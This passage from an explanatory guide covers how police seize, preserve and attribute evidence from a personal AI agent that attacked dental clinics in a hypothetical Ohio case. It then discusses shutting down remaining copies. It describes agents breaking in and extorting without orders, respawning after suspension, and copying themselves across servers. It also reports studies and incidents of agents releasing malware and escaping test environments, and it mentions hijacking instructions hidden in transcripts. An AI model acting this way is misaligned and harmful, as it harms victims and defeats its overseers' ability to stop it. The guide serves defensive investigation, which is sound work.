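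The second step could deprive investigators of information, because an agent that stays online might reveal another victim or contact its copy in Germany. But the clinics would suffer further break-ins while investigators waited, and the router or the internet provider may have records of some of the same connections.

The fourth step departs from the usual advice to pull the plug when a computer is destroying evidence. Locking the whole disk by cutting the power usually loses more evidence than letting the computer delete files one by one, and examiners can often recover deleted files.

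### The Ohio desktop, minute by minute

Suppose the desktop runs Linux, has 64 gigabytes of memory and a two-terabyte encrypted disk, and controls no equipment. The screen is unlocked, and the operator voluntarily gives officers the login and disk passwords. The agent is sending the clinics one request a second. A trained examiner with the officers has brought external drives that can each write 400 megabytes a second and a version of LiME that matches the desktop's kernel.

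Copying 64 gigabytes of memory, or about 68,700 megabytes, takes about 172 seconds with a drive that writes 400 megabytes a second. A cheap USB stick writing 100 megabytes a second would need about eleven and a half minutes. If officers left the desktop online during the copying, the agent, at one request a second, could send the clinics another 172 requests with the fast drive or 687 with the slow one.

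| Minute | What happens | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Officers move the operator away from the desktop and take the phone that the warrant covers. One photographs the screen, which shows requests to a clinic. | The operator could send the agent an order from either device. |
| 1 | An officer pulls the desktop's network cable, switches off its Wi-Fi and checks for mobile adapters. | This stops the attacks on the clinics from this machine. |
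| 2 | The requests begin to fail. The agent, still using its local model, starts searching for another network. | The agent is still active, so disconnecting it isn't enough. |
| 3 | The examiner connects a drive, lists the running programs, and suspends the agent program and the commands it started. | Freezing the programs keeps their memory intact. |
| 4 | A second agent program appears, started by a scheduled job that checks whether the first is responding. The examiner suspends it and the scheduler. | The new program can't reach the clinics, because the desktop is offline. |
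| 5 to 8 | The examiner copies the memory. | The copy may contain recent instructions and the disk's encryption key. |
| 8 to 12 | An officer checks the copy on a police laptop while the examiner tests the disk password on the desktop. | If the copy is faulty, there is still time to make another. |
| 12 to 15 | The examiner copies the agent's folder and temporary logs to a second drive. | Some Linux systems keep temporary files in memory, so a power cut would erase them. |
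| 15 | An officer pulls the power cord from the back of the desktop and labels the machine "do not switch on". | Starting it again could restart the agent. |

Pulling the power cord is better than a normal shutdown here. On most Linux systems, a normal shutdown signals programs to close and wakes any suspended ones so that they can respond, which could let the agent program run again for a few seconds.

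If the disk password failed at minute 8, officers would leave the desktop on, with the agent suspended, while the examiner copied the whole disk in its readable state. At 400 megabytes a second, two terabytes would take about 83 minutes. That copy would also be subject to smear, because the operating system would still be changing files, but it would be much more useful than a disk nobody could read.

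If the operator refused to give the login password, the examiner probably couldn't copy the memory, because that requires administrator rights. The examiner could still use the unlocked account to open the operator's own files, which would normally include the agent's folder, and to suspend the agent program if it was running under that account. Officers would need to keep the screen from locking, for example by moving the mouse every minute or so.

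If the screen was already locked, officers could still disconnect the desktop from the network, but they couldn't see whether the agent was deleting files and couldn't easily suspend it. They should leave the power on and call a specialist, unless they had good reason to think the agent was destroying more than a power cut would.

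## Preserving and reading the evidence an agent leaves

The Ohio desktop is now off. Police have a copy of its working memory, a copy of the agent's folder and a password for the encrypted disk. The clinics' logs show what reached their systems, but the agent's files are the best place to find out whether the operator ordered it. Examiners need to read those files without changing them, and they may have to prove in court that they did.

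### Copying the disk

An examiner takes the drive out of the desktop and connects it to a police computer through a write blocker, a device that lets the computer read the drive but not change it. The examiner then makes a forensic image, an exact copy of the whole drive, including the space where deleted files used to be.

To check the image, the examiner calculates hashes of the drive and the image. If the hashes match, the image is an exact copy. Murtuza used SHA-256, a common hashing method. A defence expert can repeat the calculation years later.

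Hashes prove less about the copies of the memory and the agent's folder. The examiner made both copies while the desktop was running, so no unchanged original exists to compare them with, and their hashes can show only that the copies haven't changed since. A hash also can't show that a file was accurate before police arrived, because the agent, the operator or an intruder could already have edited OpenClaw's plain-text records.

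Police also need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. Murtuza's log listed each person, the time of each transfer and what they did with the item. In Ohio, the log would start with the officer who disconnected the desktop and include every program the examiner suspended. A gap in the record doesn't usually make evidence inadmissible in a US court, but it helps the defence argue that somebody changed the files.

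### What OpenClaw records

If the Ohio agent ran on OpenClaw, examiners would probably start with Gruber and Hilgert's catalogue of OpenClaw's files, because theirs was the first forensic study of a personal AI agent.

The researchers ran a February 2026 version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine with Debian Linux. They read the source code to learn where the program was likely to store data, and they compared the disk before and after each action. They then filtered out changes caused by the operating system's background activity and checked the rest against the actions they had taken.

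They sorted the evidence into five kinds:

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main records in OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | How the agent reached a decision | Reasoning text in the session transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | What the operator set the agent up to do, and what it was able to do | Settings and their backups, instruction files, credentials |
| Knowledge | What the agent had stored about its user and its work | Daily memory logs, long-term memory, user profile |
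| Communication | Who contacted the agent and what they could see | Messages in the transcripts, chat app settings, uploaded files |
| Actions | What the agent did and when | Tool calls and results, scheduled-job histories, subagent records |

The session transcripts are the richest source of evidence because they contain the user's messages, the model's replies and reasoning, and every use of a tool. Messages from Telegram can also include the sender's name, handle and account number. Each transcript is a text file with one record per line, and each record links to the one before it.

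Each time the agent uses a tool, the transcript records a request and a result. The request contains the tool's name, the details (such as the exact command) and an identifying number. The result contains the same number, the output and a marker for errors, so an examiner can tell whether an attempted break-in succeeded. OpenClaw's separate runtime logs, which record events as the program runs, use the same numbers. If a tool call appears in a log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript.

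Memory files are harder to use because they change, and the version police seize may differ from the one the agent had on the night of a break-in. If the agent edited a memory file with its own tools, the transcript should contain the edit, so an examiner can work back to an earlier version. The transcript won't show changes the operator made in a text editor.

Settings are easier to date because OpenClaw keeps backups of its main settings file, each with the time of its last change. The latest backup from before the break-in should closely match the settings that night. Comparing backups could show, for example, that someone had loosened the agent's permissions an hour earlier.

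OpenClaw keeps the definition of each scheduled job and a history of its runs, which helps examiners find actions that no message prompted. Subagents have their own transcripts, which label instructions from the main agent "user", as if a person had typed them. The examiner has to find the matching request in the main agent's transcript before deciding who gave the order.

Gruber and Hilgert released a free tool that extracts and links these records, but other agent programs may keep far fewer. The two researchers compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building agents, in which Walker and colleagues recovered no reasoning and no structured record of the agents' actions.

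### What restarting the agent would destroy

OpenClaw writes its runtime logs to a temporary folder, usually one file per day. Its logging software deletes files more than 24 hours old whenever it starts. An agent that has run for three weeks without a restart could have three weeks of logs, and restarting it would delete nearly all of them. Once the desktop has spent two days in an evidence room, every log is old enough to be deleted, so an officer who switches the computer on could lose them all.

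Logs may already have been lost this way in Ohio. Four minutes into the seizure, a scheduled job started a second agent program, whose logging software would have deleted the older logs about eight minutes before the examiner copied the temporary folder. The examiner should record this possible deletion, because missing logs could otherwise look as if the operator had tried to hide something. Fragments of the logs might survive in the memory copy, particularly because Debian 13 keeps its temporary folder in memory by default.

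If the logs are lost, investigators should still find the commands in the transcripts, but they may struggle to work out what the agent was able to do. Gruber and Hilgert found lists of the tools available to the model in the logs, and OpenClaw didn't reliably keep this information elsewhere.

Retention differs for the other records:

- **Deleted sessions** usually survive. OpenClaw removes the session from its index but keeps the transcript, adding the word "deleted" and the time to the file's name. An operator who thinks they have erased a conversation may have left police both the conversation and the time they tried to get rid of it.
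- **The list of subagent runs** is short-lived. Depending on the settings, OpenClaw removes an entry as soon as the subagent finishes or about 60 minutes after creating it. The subagent's transcript often remains.
- **Memory files, settings and job histories** had no automatic deletion period in the study, but Gruber and Hilgert didn't test how long the evidence lasts. A restarted agent could rewrite any of them.

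If the computer were online, a restart could also send the agent back to the clinics from inside a police building.

### Storing an agent safely

Examiners should therefore work only on copies of the drive. If they need to run the agent program, perhaps to check what a setting does, they can start a copy in a virtual machine with no network connection. They should remove the credentials from that copy and set the virtual machine's clock to the time of the seizure, so that the program doesn't treat the last day's logs as old.

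Even a copy in storage needs protection, because anyone who takes it could run the agent again. It also contains the clinics' passwords and their patients' appointments. Police should encrypt it and limit access to named people.

The defence is normally entitled to examine the evidence too. A judge can set conditions, such as having the defence expert work on a computer with no internet access.

The transcripts can run to thousands of pages, so police may want to use another AI model to read them. The transcripts include text from websites and emails, which may contain instructions meant to hijack an AI system, and the model could follow those instructions. The model should have no internet access and no ability to change files, and a person should check every passage the case depends on.

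### What a locally run model leaves behind

The software that runs an open-weight model may keep its own records, which examiners can use to check OpenClaw's transcripts. The next table draws on Murtuza's study of three such programs in their August 2025 versions.

| Software | Records of typed prompts | Records of requests from an agent program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM Studio | Full conversations, with times and the model's name | A history of every request, and server logs with times and the requesting computer's address |
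| Ollama | Prompts but not replies | Server logs with times, and possibly the text if the user turned on detailed logging |
| llama.cpp | Only prompts typed as part of the command that started the program | No dedicated history identified |

Murtuza tested the recovery of typed conversations, so the results don't show how much an examiner could read from LM Studio's request history, which seems ideal for investigating an agent. Murtuza also assumed that the suspect hadn't encrypted the disk or used advanced methods to hide evidence.

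If neither the agent program nor the model software saved a prompt, the memory copy may be the only source of it. Part of the prompt might also survive in the swap file, disk space the operating system uses when memory runs short. Police are unlikely to recover weeks of prompts this way, because programs constantly reuse memory.

The model files are also evidence. Ollama keeps a list of hashes for each model it downloads. If the hashes of the Ohio model match those of the published version, nobody has altered the model, for example to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Examiners can often find a model that someone has renamed or moved, because files in the widely used GGUF format begin with those four letters.

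### Sorting actions by who started them

Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each action into one of four groups: the operator ordered it, the agent inferred it from a vague order, the agent took it on its own initiative, or the evidence is inconclusive. An examiner starts with the harmful action and works backwards through the linked records. If the agent's reasoning just before a tool call mentions a message, a note in memory or a scheduled job, the examiner looks for where that item came from.

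The table below applies this test to an invented night on the Ohio desktop.

| Time | What the records contain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:02 | The operator's Telegram account tells the agent to find out whether a bicycle shop pays for reports of software flaws. The agent opens the shop's website. | Ordered by the operator |
| 21:10 | The same account tells it to "find something that pays, maybe clinics". The agent makes a list of dental clinics with online booking. | Inferred from a vague order |
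| 21:46 | The agent uses a flaw to download 40 appointment records from one clinic. Its reasoning is that proof will make the report worth more. | Disputed |
| 22:15 | The agent creates a scheduled job for 03:00 to "follow up unpaid leads". No message asks for this. | Started by the agent |
| 03:00 | The job runs, and the agent emails the clinic a demand for payment. | Started by the agent |
| 03:12 | A subagent's transcript contains an instruction labelled "user" to get into a second clinic's system. The main transcript contains the request that created the subagent. | Started by the agent |
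| 04:30 | A third clinic's logs show a break-in from the house's network address. The desktop has no transcript for that time, and the runtime logs are gone. | Undeterminable |

The 21:46 download could reasonably go in either of two groups. A prosecutor would point out that the operator suggested clinics and wanted money, and that the agent's reasoning connects the download to both. The defence would say that the operator lawfully asked for flaws that companies pay to hear about, and never mentioned taking records. The examiner should set out the chain of records and explain the disagreement instead of choosing a label that sounds certain.

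Missing records could change some of the other results. Without a record of the agent creating the 03:00 job, police could not rule out that the operator had added it by hand. If police had only the subagent's transcript, they could wrongly tell a judge that the operator ordered the second break-in.

The operator, the agent or a stranger using the house's connection could be responsible for the 04:30 break-in. OpenClaw keeps the transcripts of deleted sessions, so a missing transcript suggests that someone removed the file directly or that the break-in didn't go through OpenClaw.

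Whether the operator gave the agent an order depends on who was using the Telegram account. The operator's phone might help show whether they sent the messages themselves.

Examiners should also separate what the agent recorded from what the operator saw. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer and hides the reasoning and tool use. If the agent's reply after the download was "found a good lead", the operator may not have known about the 40 records, even though the full account was on their disk. If the reply described the download and the operator answered "nice, get more", that would suggest the operator knew about it and encouraged the later break-ins. The test helps show who started an action, but whether the operator had the intent or knowledge that an offence requires is a separate legal question.

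### Why a rerun can't prove what happened

Gruber and Hilgert's experiments suggest that police can't settle the 21:46 dispute by giving a copy of the agent the same messages and watching what it does. The researchers kept everything they could the same and still couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically each time.

An agent may act differently when it is run again, for three reasons. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same text can lead to different tool calls. The agent program also builds a new document for the model each time, and small changes in memory or other files can alter that document. Finally, websites and other outside services may respond differently.

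If the copy broke into a simulated clinic, that would show that the agent could do so without an explicit order, but not that it did so on the night in question. If the copy refused twenty times, that would be some evidence that the original agent had received another instruction, though the difference could also be due to something missing from the reconstruction.

Police have a better chance of exactly reproducing a local model's output because they have the same model file and can control its random choices. But they would also need the original random starting number and the exact text the model received, which OpenClaw doesn't keep in full. In long sessions, OpenClaw also gives the model a summary in place of older messages, and the transcript marks where this happened. If the operator had once written "never enter a system without permission", the message would still be in the transcript,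 but the summary might have left it out. The operator could then be telling the truth about giving an instruction that the model no longer had.

Reasoning text is also limited as evidence. The companies behind Claude and Gemini return a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted version that investigators can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Gemini model detailed and useful. An open-weight model often produces its reasoning as ordinary text, so police may learn more from the Ohio agent's local model than from the provider's model it falls back on. Even then, the text may not explain the decision correctly. Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that a model's reasoning text often omits information that influenced its answer.

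The uncertainty is mostly about why the model acted. Settings, credentials and folder layout stayed the same across the researchers' repeated runs because ordinary software creates them. An examiner can also be fairly confident that a tool-call record describes a command the program ran.

### Records at the model provider

A model provider may have its own copy of the exchanges the Ohio agent had with its model, which neither the operator nor the agent can normally edit. If that copy matches the transcript on the desktop, the defence will struggle to argue that somebody rewrote the transcript. The provider may also be able to decrypt the reasoning stored on the desktop, although it is unclear whether a warrant for its records would require it to.

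Some customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider, with some exceptions, doesn't store prompts or replies after processing them. A preservation request can't recover this data, so the provider may have nothing to hand over.

In a December 3, 2026 memo, the Justice Department directed prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people told an AI system to do and what it did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Prosecutors should also ask whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks. This guidance could matter if an agent ran on a small company's office server.

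The Justice Department's memo on corporate use of AI isn't aimed at someone running an agent at home. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo doesn't require even companies to keep records in any particular way. A private operator can therefore usually turn off logging legally, but destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

### Using the evidence in court

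Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what they say it is. Rule 902(14) makes this easier for a copied drive by letting a qualified person certify the copy, usually by its hash, instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for records that a computer system produced, but neither certificate proves that the contents are true.

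The rule against hearsay limits the use of statements made outside court, but it allows prosecutors to use the operator's own messages in the agent's records against the operator. Courts generally don't apply the rule to records that software produces automatically, such as the time and text of a command, because it applies to statements by people.

A claim by the agent, such as "my operator told me to take the records", is harder to use as evidence. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who sees a gap in the rules of evidence when a witness without expert knowledge repeats an AI system's conclusion. Bellin would treat AI statements as hearsay, which would keep many of them out but let a judge admit others under the existing exceptions. Until the law changes, prosecutors would be unwise to build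 a case on the agent's accusation, since the agent may have made it up.

An examiner who testifies that the agent started the 03:00 demand is giving an expert opinion. Under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, the judge must decide whether the examiner's method is reliable, based on factors such as testing, error rates and acceptance by other experts. Comparing disk images is an established method that others can repeat. The four-way test for sorting actions is harder to defend as reliable, because Gruber and Hilgert didn't measure how often examiners agree when they use it.

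The examiner who analyzed the evidence should also be available to testify, because the Supreme Court has limited when prosecutors can present an absent analyst's findings through a different expert. It did so in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a case about drug tests.

A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. The version published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated evidence". Most commenters thought that term was too broad (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The committee's revised draft covers only AI, normally requires an expert to explain the system and requires the party to give advance notice. Under its explanatory note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output, all of which could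 be difficult to establish for an agent like OpenClaw.

The rule isn't close to taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided in May 2026 not to move the rule forward, and that the committee above it sent the rule back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials were moving towards shelving the project. A federal court hearing the Ohio case would have to use the existing rules.

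Rule 707 probably wouldn't affect most of the agent's records, because a list of commands isn't an expert opinion. It would matter more if a detective used an AI tool to sort thousands of the agent's actions and then presented the results to the jury without being able to explain how the tool worked. Prosecutors can avoid that problem by having a qualified examiner check the records and testify to their own conclusions.

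The operator might also claim that the agent forged the 21:10 message about clinics. The same committee has drafted a rule on AI fabrications. Under that rule, the operator would first have to produce evidence of forgery, and prosecutors would then have to show that the message was more likely than not genuine. Furman says the committee is keeping the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem; only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with it. In Ohio, officers also seized the operator's phone, and a matching message there would be much better evidence than the agent's transcript alone.

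## Checking whether disconnecting the machine has ended the harm

The Ohio desktop is in an evidence room with its power off, and the clinics' logs show no new requests from the house. But the copy in Germany can still attack, and so can anyone else who has the clinics' passwords. Harm can also continue without another attack, because a clinic that received a demand last night may pay it this afternoon.

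### What stops and what continues

How much the seizure achieved depends on where the agent program was running.

| Arrangement | What stops when the machine in the house goes offline | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program on a local machine, provider's model | The agent's attacks on outside computers and its use of the model | The provider account, which still works for anyone who has the key |
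| Program on a local machine, open-weight model | The agent's attacks on outside computers, though it can keep working on the machine itself until officers suspend it or cut the power | Nothing at a model provider, but anyone can download the same model again |
| Program on a rented cloud server | Nothing, unless the agent was waiting for approvals from the operator's machine | The agent, with its memory, scheduled jobs and credentials |
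| Several copies in different places | Only the copy on that machine | Every other copy, including any that can take over the missing one's work |

Even if the agent's only copy was on the desktop, its earlier actions can still cause harm. It may have scheduled a message through an email service for next Monday. The clinics' passwords work until the clinics change them, and the agent may have saved them in an outside storage account, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's passwords. The operator's card may keep paying for the German server every month.

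Anything the agent published also stays up. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (2026) that in May OpenAI's agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The investigators worked only from the packages, which were still public in September. They also found that the agents had tried to steal users' keys, but couldn't tell whether the attempts had succeeded. Switching off the agents wouldn't have removed the packages or cancelled a stolen key.

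The agent may also have left software on a hacked system. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three agents had to convert the same software into different programming languages. The agents released self-copying malware against one another. Such malware doesn't need a model to run, so it can keep spreading after police have stopped the agent that released it.

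### A closing procedure

Police could deal with what remains in this order:

1. **List every outside account and server.** The agent's settings and credentials are the place to start, but it may have opened accounts that appear only in its transcripts. Examiners should also check its memory files, its scheduled jobs, receipts in its email and the connections recorded by the house's router.
2. **Preserve the records.** Police ask each company to keep what it has. They ask the German hosting company for a snapshot, which is a copy of the server's disk, and sometimes its working memory, at one moment.
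3. **Revoke the credentials.** The clinics change their passwords and end any open sessions, because a new password doesn't always log out somebody who is already in. The companies that issued the agent's own keys cancel them.
4. **Have the model provider close the account,** along with any others it can link to the same customer.
5. **Suspend the cloud servers** without deleting them.
6. **Warn the victims.** Each one needs to know what the agent took, when it got in and what it may have left behind. The files may also name victims who haven't noticed anything.
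7. **Watch for renewed activity.**

The revocations, the account closure and the suspension should happen within minutes of each other if possible, because a copy that loses one account may still have time to switch to another or move its files. Police mostly have to ask other people to do these things, because a warrant for the house doesn't let officers log in to the agent's accounts. The German company may refuse to act without an order from a German authority.

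Some warnings are too urgent to give in the order they're listed. If the transcripts show that a clinic has agreed to pay today, somebody should phone the clinic before doing anything else.

Companies that run their own agents can do much of this with one command. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. That works if the company manages all of the agent's access. A home operator's agent may have credentials from a dozen unrelated companies, in which case police have to contact each company separately.

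### Why revoking first can lose evidence

If police have an account closed before sending a preservation request, the company may start deleting the account's contents before the request arrives. Ending an account's open sessions can erase the list of those sessions, which may include the network address of a copy of the agent that nobody knew about. If the operator's bank cancels the card that pays for the German server, the hosting company may eventually delete the disk for non-payment.

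Victims can destroy evidence by mistake. A clinic that finds an unfamiliar user account on its booking system will want to delete it, but the account's history may show what the agent did. The clinic should save the history and its logs before disabling the account.

Revocation can also alert a surviving copy. When the German copy tries its revoked key, the error message becomes part of the text its model receives. The model may then try another key, delete logs, or move to a different server.

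Preserving evidence still shouldn't delay protecting victims for long. Saving a clinic's logs may take a few minutes, and then the clinic can change its passwords. If the German copy is attacking someone and the hosting company needs a day to make a snapshot, police should ask the company to suspend the server immediately. They will probably lose the server's working memory but keep its disk, which should hold most of the agent's files.

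### What a model provider can and can't stop

Closing the provider account would have had little effect on the Ohio desktop, because its main model was open-weight. Even deleting the public download wouldn't affect copies people already have. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) conclude in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that it becomes very hard to prevent the use of a powerful model once its files are public.

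The German copy may be easier to stop. Many cheap rented servers have no graphics card, so they can run only small or slow models. If the operator chose one of these, the copy may depend on the AI provider's model, and closing the account with that provider could stop it within seconds.

If the operator has accounts at several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, closing one account leaves the agent able to use the others. Each provider also has only part of the evidence of misuse. Police should therefore check the agent's settings to find every model it could use, and contact all the providers together.

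The provider can also help police find other copies. If officers disconnected the desktop at 9:15 and the provider received a request with the desktop's model key at 9:40, another program or person has that key. The provider's records may include the network address the request came from. Police should ask for this information before the account closes, even if the provider can't stop the agent.

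### How well agents can copy themselves

The closing procedure is much easier if a person set up every copy, because the list of copies stays the same length while police work through it. An agent that can copy itself could keep adding to the list. In the worst case, copies would be spread across hacked and rented machines in many countries, and any that police missed could replace the ones they removed.

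In 2025, researchers hadn't shown a model breaking into another machine and then copying itself there. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the job into smaller tasks and tested five models on them in RepliBench. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of copying themselves, but could do many of the tasks and were improving fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the best models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and keep their access. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also found significant obstacles to lasting copies, including models losing track of earlier information.

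Those tests measured ability, while *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examined whether 21 agents would copy themselves in realistic work settings without being directly told to. The risk was widespread but depended heavily on the situation, so a test in one setting may be a poor guide to how an agent in somebody's house will behave.

By May 2026, agents could complete the whole process in a laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model and agent program on it. Excluding refusals, the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Opus installed an open-weight model's files because it had no access to its own. Air and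 colleagues note that in a 2025 test by Pan and colleagues, an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but it had direct access to the target and did not need to break in.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three servers in a row, in three countries, in 2 hours 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. Each copy took about 54 minutes on average, which is less time than most police forces would need to get a response from a foreign company.

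The conditions were favourable, though, because each server had one easy flaw, no other defences and an expensive data-centre graphics processor. Long chains were also unreliable. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three. Real copies could try again, but each failed break-in gives defenders another chance to notice.

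Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts thought it was too soon to panic. One thought the new part was the speed of improvement, which seems right, since the rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year.

### Doubts about hardware, cost and hiding

Few homes have a data-centre processor, so it matters whether an agent could spread across cheaper machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) think small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. The two Anthropic researchers found that a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They expect a population of such copies to grow slowly, taking days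 to double.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. But the devices had an open connection that required no login, and GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Critics attacked these details. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication or hacking, and that the researchers had designed the set-up to succeed.

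Kurtzer is right that the test didn't show a complete copy surviving on those devices. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged both limits and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). They expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at the same rate.

Speed is another obstacle. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) a second, so a 300-token request to use a tool would take about 13 minutes. Smaller models are faster but make more mistakes. When Saxton let a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer control three devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. This was one person's informal test, but a model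 that makes such mistakes would probably struggle to run an extortion scheme.

Copies also have to pay for their computing power or steal it. A rented server will stop running if the payments stop, and the owner of a hacked computer may notice that it has become slow and hot. Moving a large model is conspicuous too. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters is 54 gigabytes, which would take six hours to send over a home line that uploads 20 megabits a second. These obstacles make large populations of capable agents on ordinary home computers less likely for now, though copies could still hide, especially in a data centre where heavy use is normal.

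### What agents have done outside the laboratory

In the real intrusions of 2026, agents broke into systems, but there is no sign that they spread as agents did in the tests. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic said Claude hadn't copied itself out in any of the first three cases it disclosed of Claude breaking into real organisations' systems. The agents that Kitts and colleagues studied made many accounts and uploaded many packages, which isn't the same as installing new agents. Live Science also mentions an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. A copy of the agent would also have needed computing power, but the agent used what it took for mining.

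None of these accounts describes an agent installing a working copy of itself on a stranger's machine. In most cases today, police should expect a short list of copies that the operator set up, but they should still check. If the Ohio transcripts show that the operator rented the German server and installed the agent on it, the operator can probably say whether there are other copies. If the agent rented the server itself, the operator may not know, and police should search the transcripts for every similar attempt.

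### Removing copies faster than they appear

If an agent copies itself, police need to remove the copies faster than new ones appear. A simple model can only illustrate how much faster, because nobody has measured these rates for real agents.

Suppose there are N copies of the agent at the start of a day. During the day they create cN new copies, bringing the total to N(1 + c). Police, hosting companies and owners then remove a share d of the total, leaving N(1 + c)(1 − d). The population shrinks only if (1 + c)(1 − d) is less than 1, which means d must be greater than c/(1 + c).

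If c is 10%, the population doubles in about seven days when nobody removes anything, which fits Zhou and Freeman's "doubling time of days". The threshold for d is 0.10/1.10, or about 9.1%. It is slightly below 10% because the removals include some of that day's new copies. Starting from 40 copies, the results are:

| Share removed each day | Daily change | Copies after 20 days | Copies after 30 days |
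| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | up 10% | 269 | 698 |
| 5% | up 4.5% | 96 | 150 |
| 10% | down 1% | 33 | 30 |
| 25% | down 17.5% | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

If police removed 5% of the copies every day for a month, there would be almost four times as many at the end as at the start. Removing 10% a day would barely reduce the number.

One large operation can also fail. Suppose police remove 36 of the 40 copies in a morning, miss four and then stop looking. At 10% growth a day, the four become 40 again in about 25 days. If police missed ten, it would take about 15 days. Missing a few is easy, even when searching one's own records. Anthropic's first search for intrusions by its models missed one.

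Police can also try to lower c by repairing the insecure devices that copies spread to. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Halving c to 5% would lower the threshold to about 4.8%, so removing 5% of copies a day would just be enough. If c rose instead, the job could quickly become unmanageable. If copies doubled every day, police would have to remove more than half of them daily.

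The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- Removal usually gets harder. Police find the careless copies first, so d may fall as the population shrinks.
- Growth may slow down as copies run out of vulnerable machines, or speed up if the model improves.
- Copies often share something. Cancelling one model key could stop thirty of them at once, while a smooth daily percentage assumes that police find them separately.
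- The numbers are averages. "Fewer than one" copy can still mean one real copy, and that copy can start again.
- The operator can start new copies by hand, and somebody can hack a cleaned machine again if its owner never repaired the flaw.
- One copy that controls a hospital's records matters more than thirty that do nothing.

In the Ohio case, c is probably zero. One of the two known copies is already off, and police mainly need to find out whether there are any others.

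### When police can stop looking

A few quiet days aren't enough to show that the harm has ended, because an agent may have nothing scheduled until next month. Police could reasonably end the response, though not the criminal investigation, when they can say that:

- the company or person in charge of each account and server on the list has confirmed closing it, suspending it or returning it to its rightful owner
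- every known victim has changed the affected credentials and looked for accounts and programs the agent left behind
- examiners know who set up each copy and have found no sign of another
- nobody has tried to use the old credentials during a fixed waiting period
- no intrusion remains unexplained.

Once a clinic has changed a password, it can record any attempt to log in with the old one. The attempt will fail, but it may show that another copy of the agent or another person has the password. The clinic should first check whether the attempt came from a receptionist's phone that still has the old password saved.

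How long police should wait depends on how often the agent acted. Suppose a surviving copy would contact a clinic once a week on average, at random times. The chance that it makes no contact for t weeks is e^(−t), which is about 37% after one week and 5% after three. Three times the average interval is a reasonable minimum wait, but only if the copy behaves as it did before. If the agent's files include a monthly job, police should wait until at least the next date on which it would run. An agent that has noticed the seizure and stopped acting could stay inactive for longer than police are likely to wait.

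The Ohio case would fail the last test on the list, because nobody has explained the 04:30 break-in at the third clinic. It could have come from a copy of the agent on another device in the house, such as an old laptop. Seizing the desktop wouldn't have affected that laptop, which would be back online as soon as somebody reconnected the router. Police should compare the router's list of devices with what they found in the house before they tell the clinics that the break-ins have ended.

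## Legal authority over machines reached remotely or held abroad

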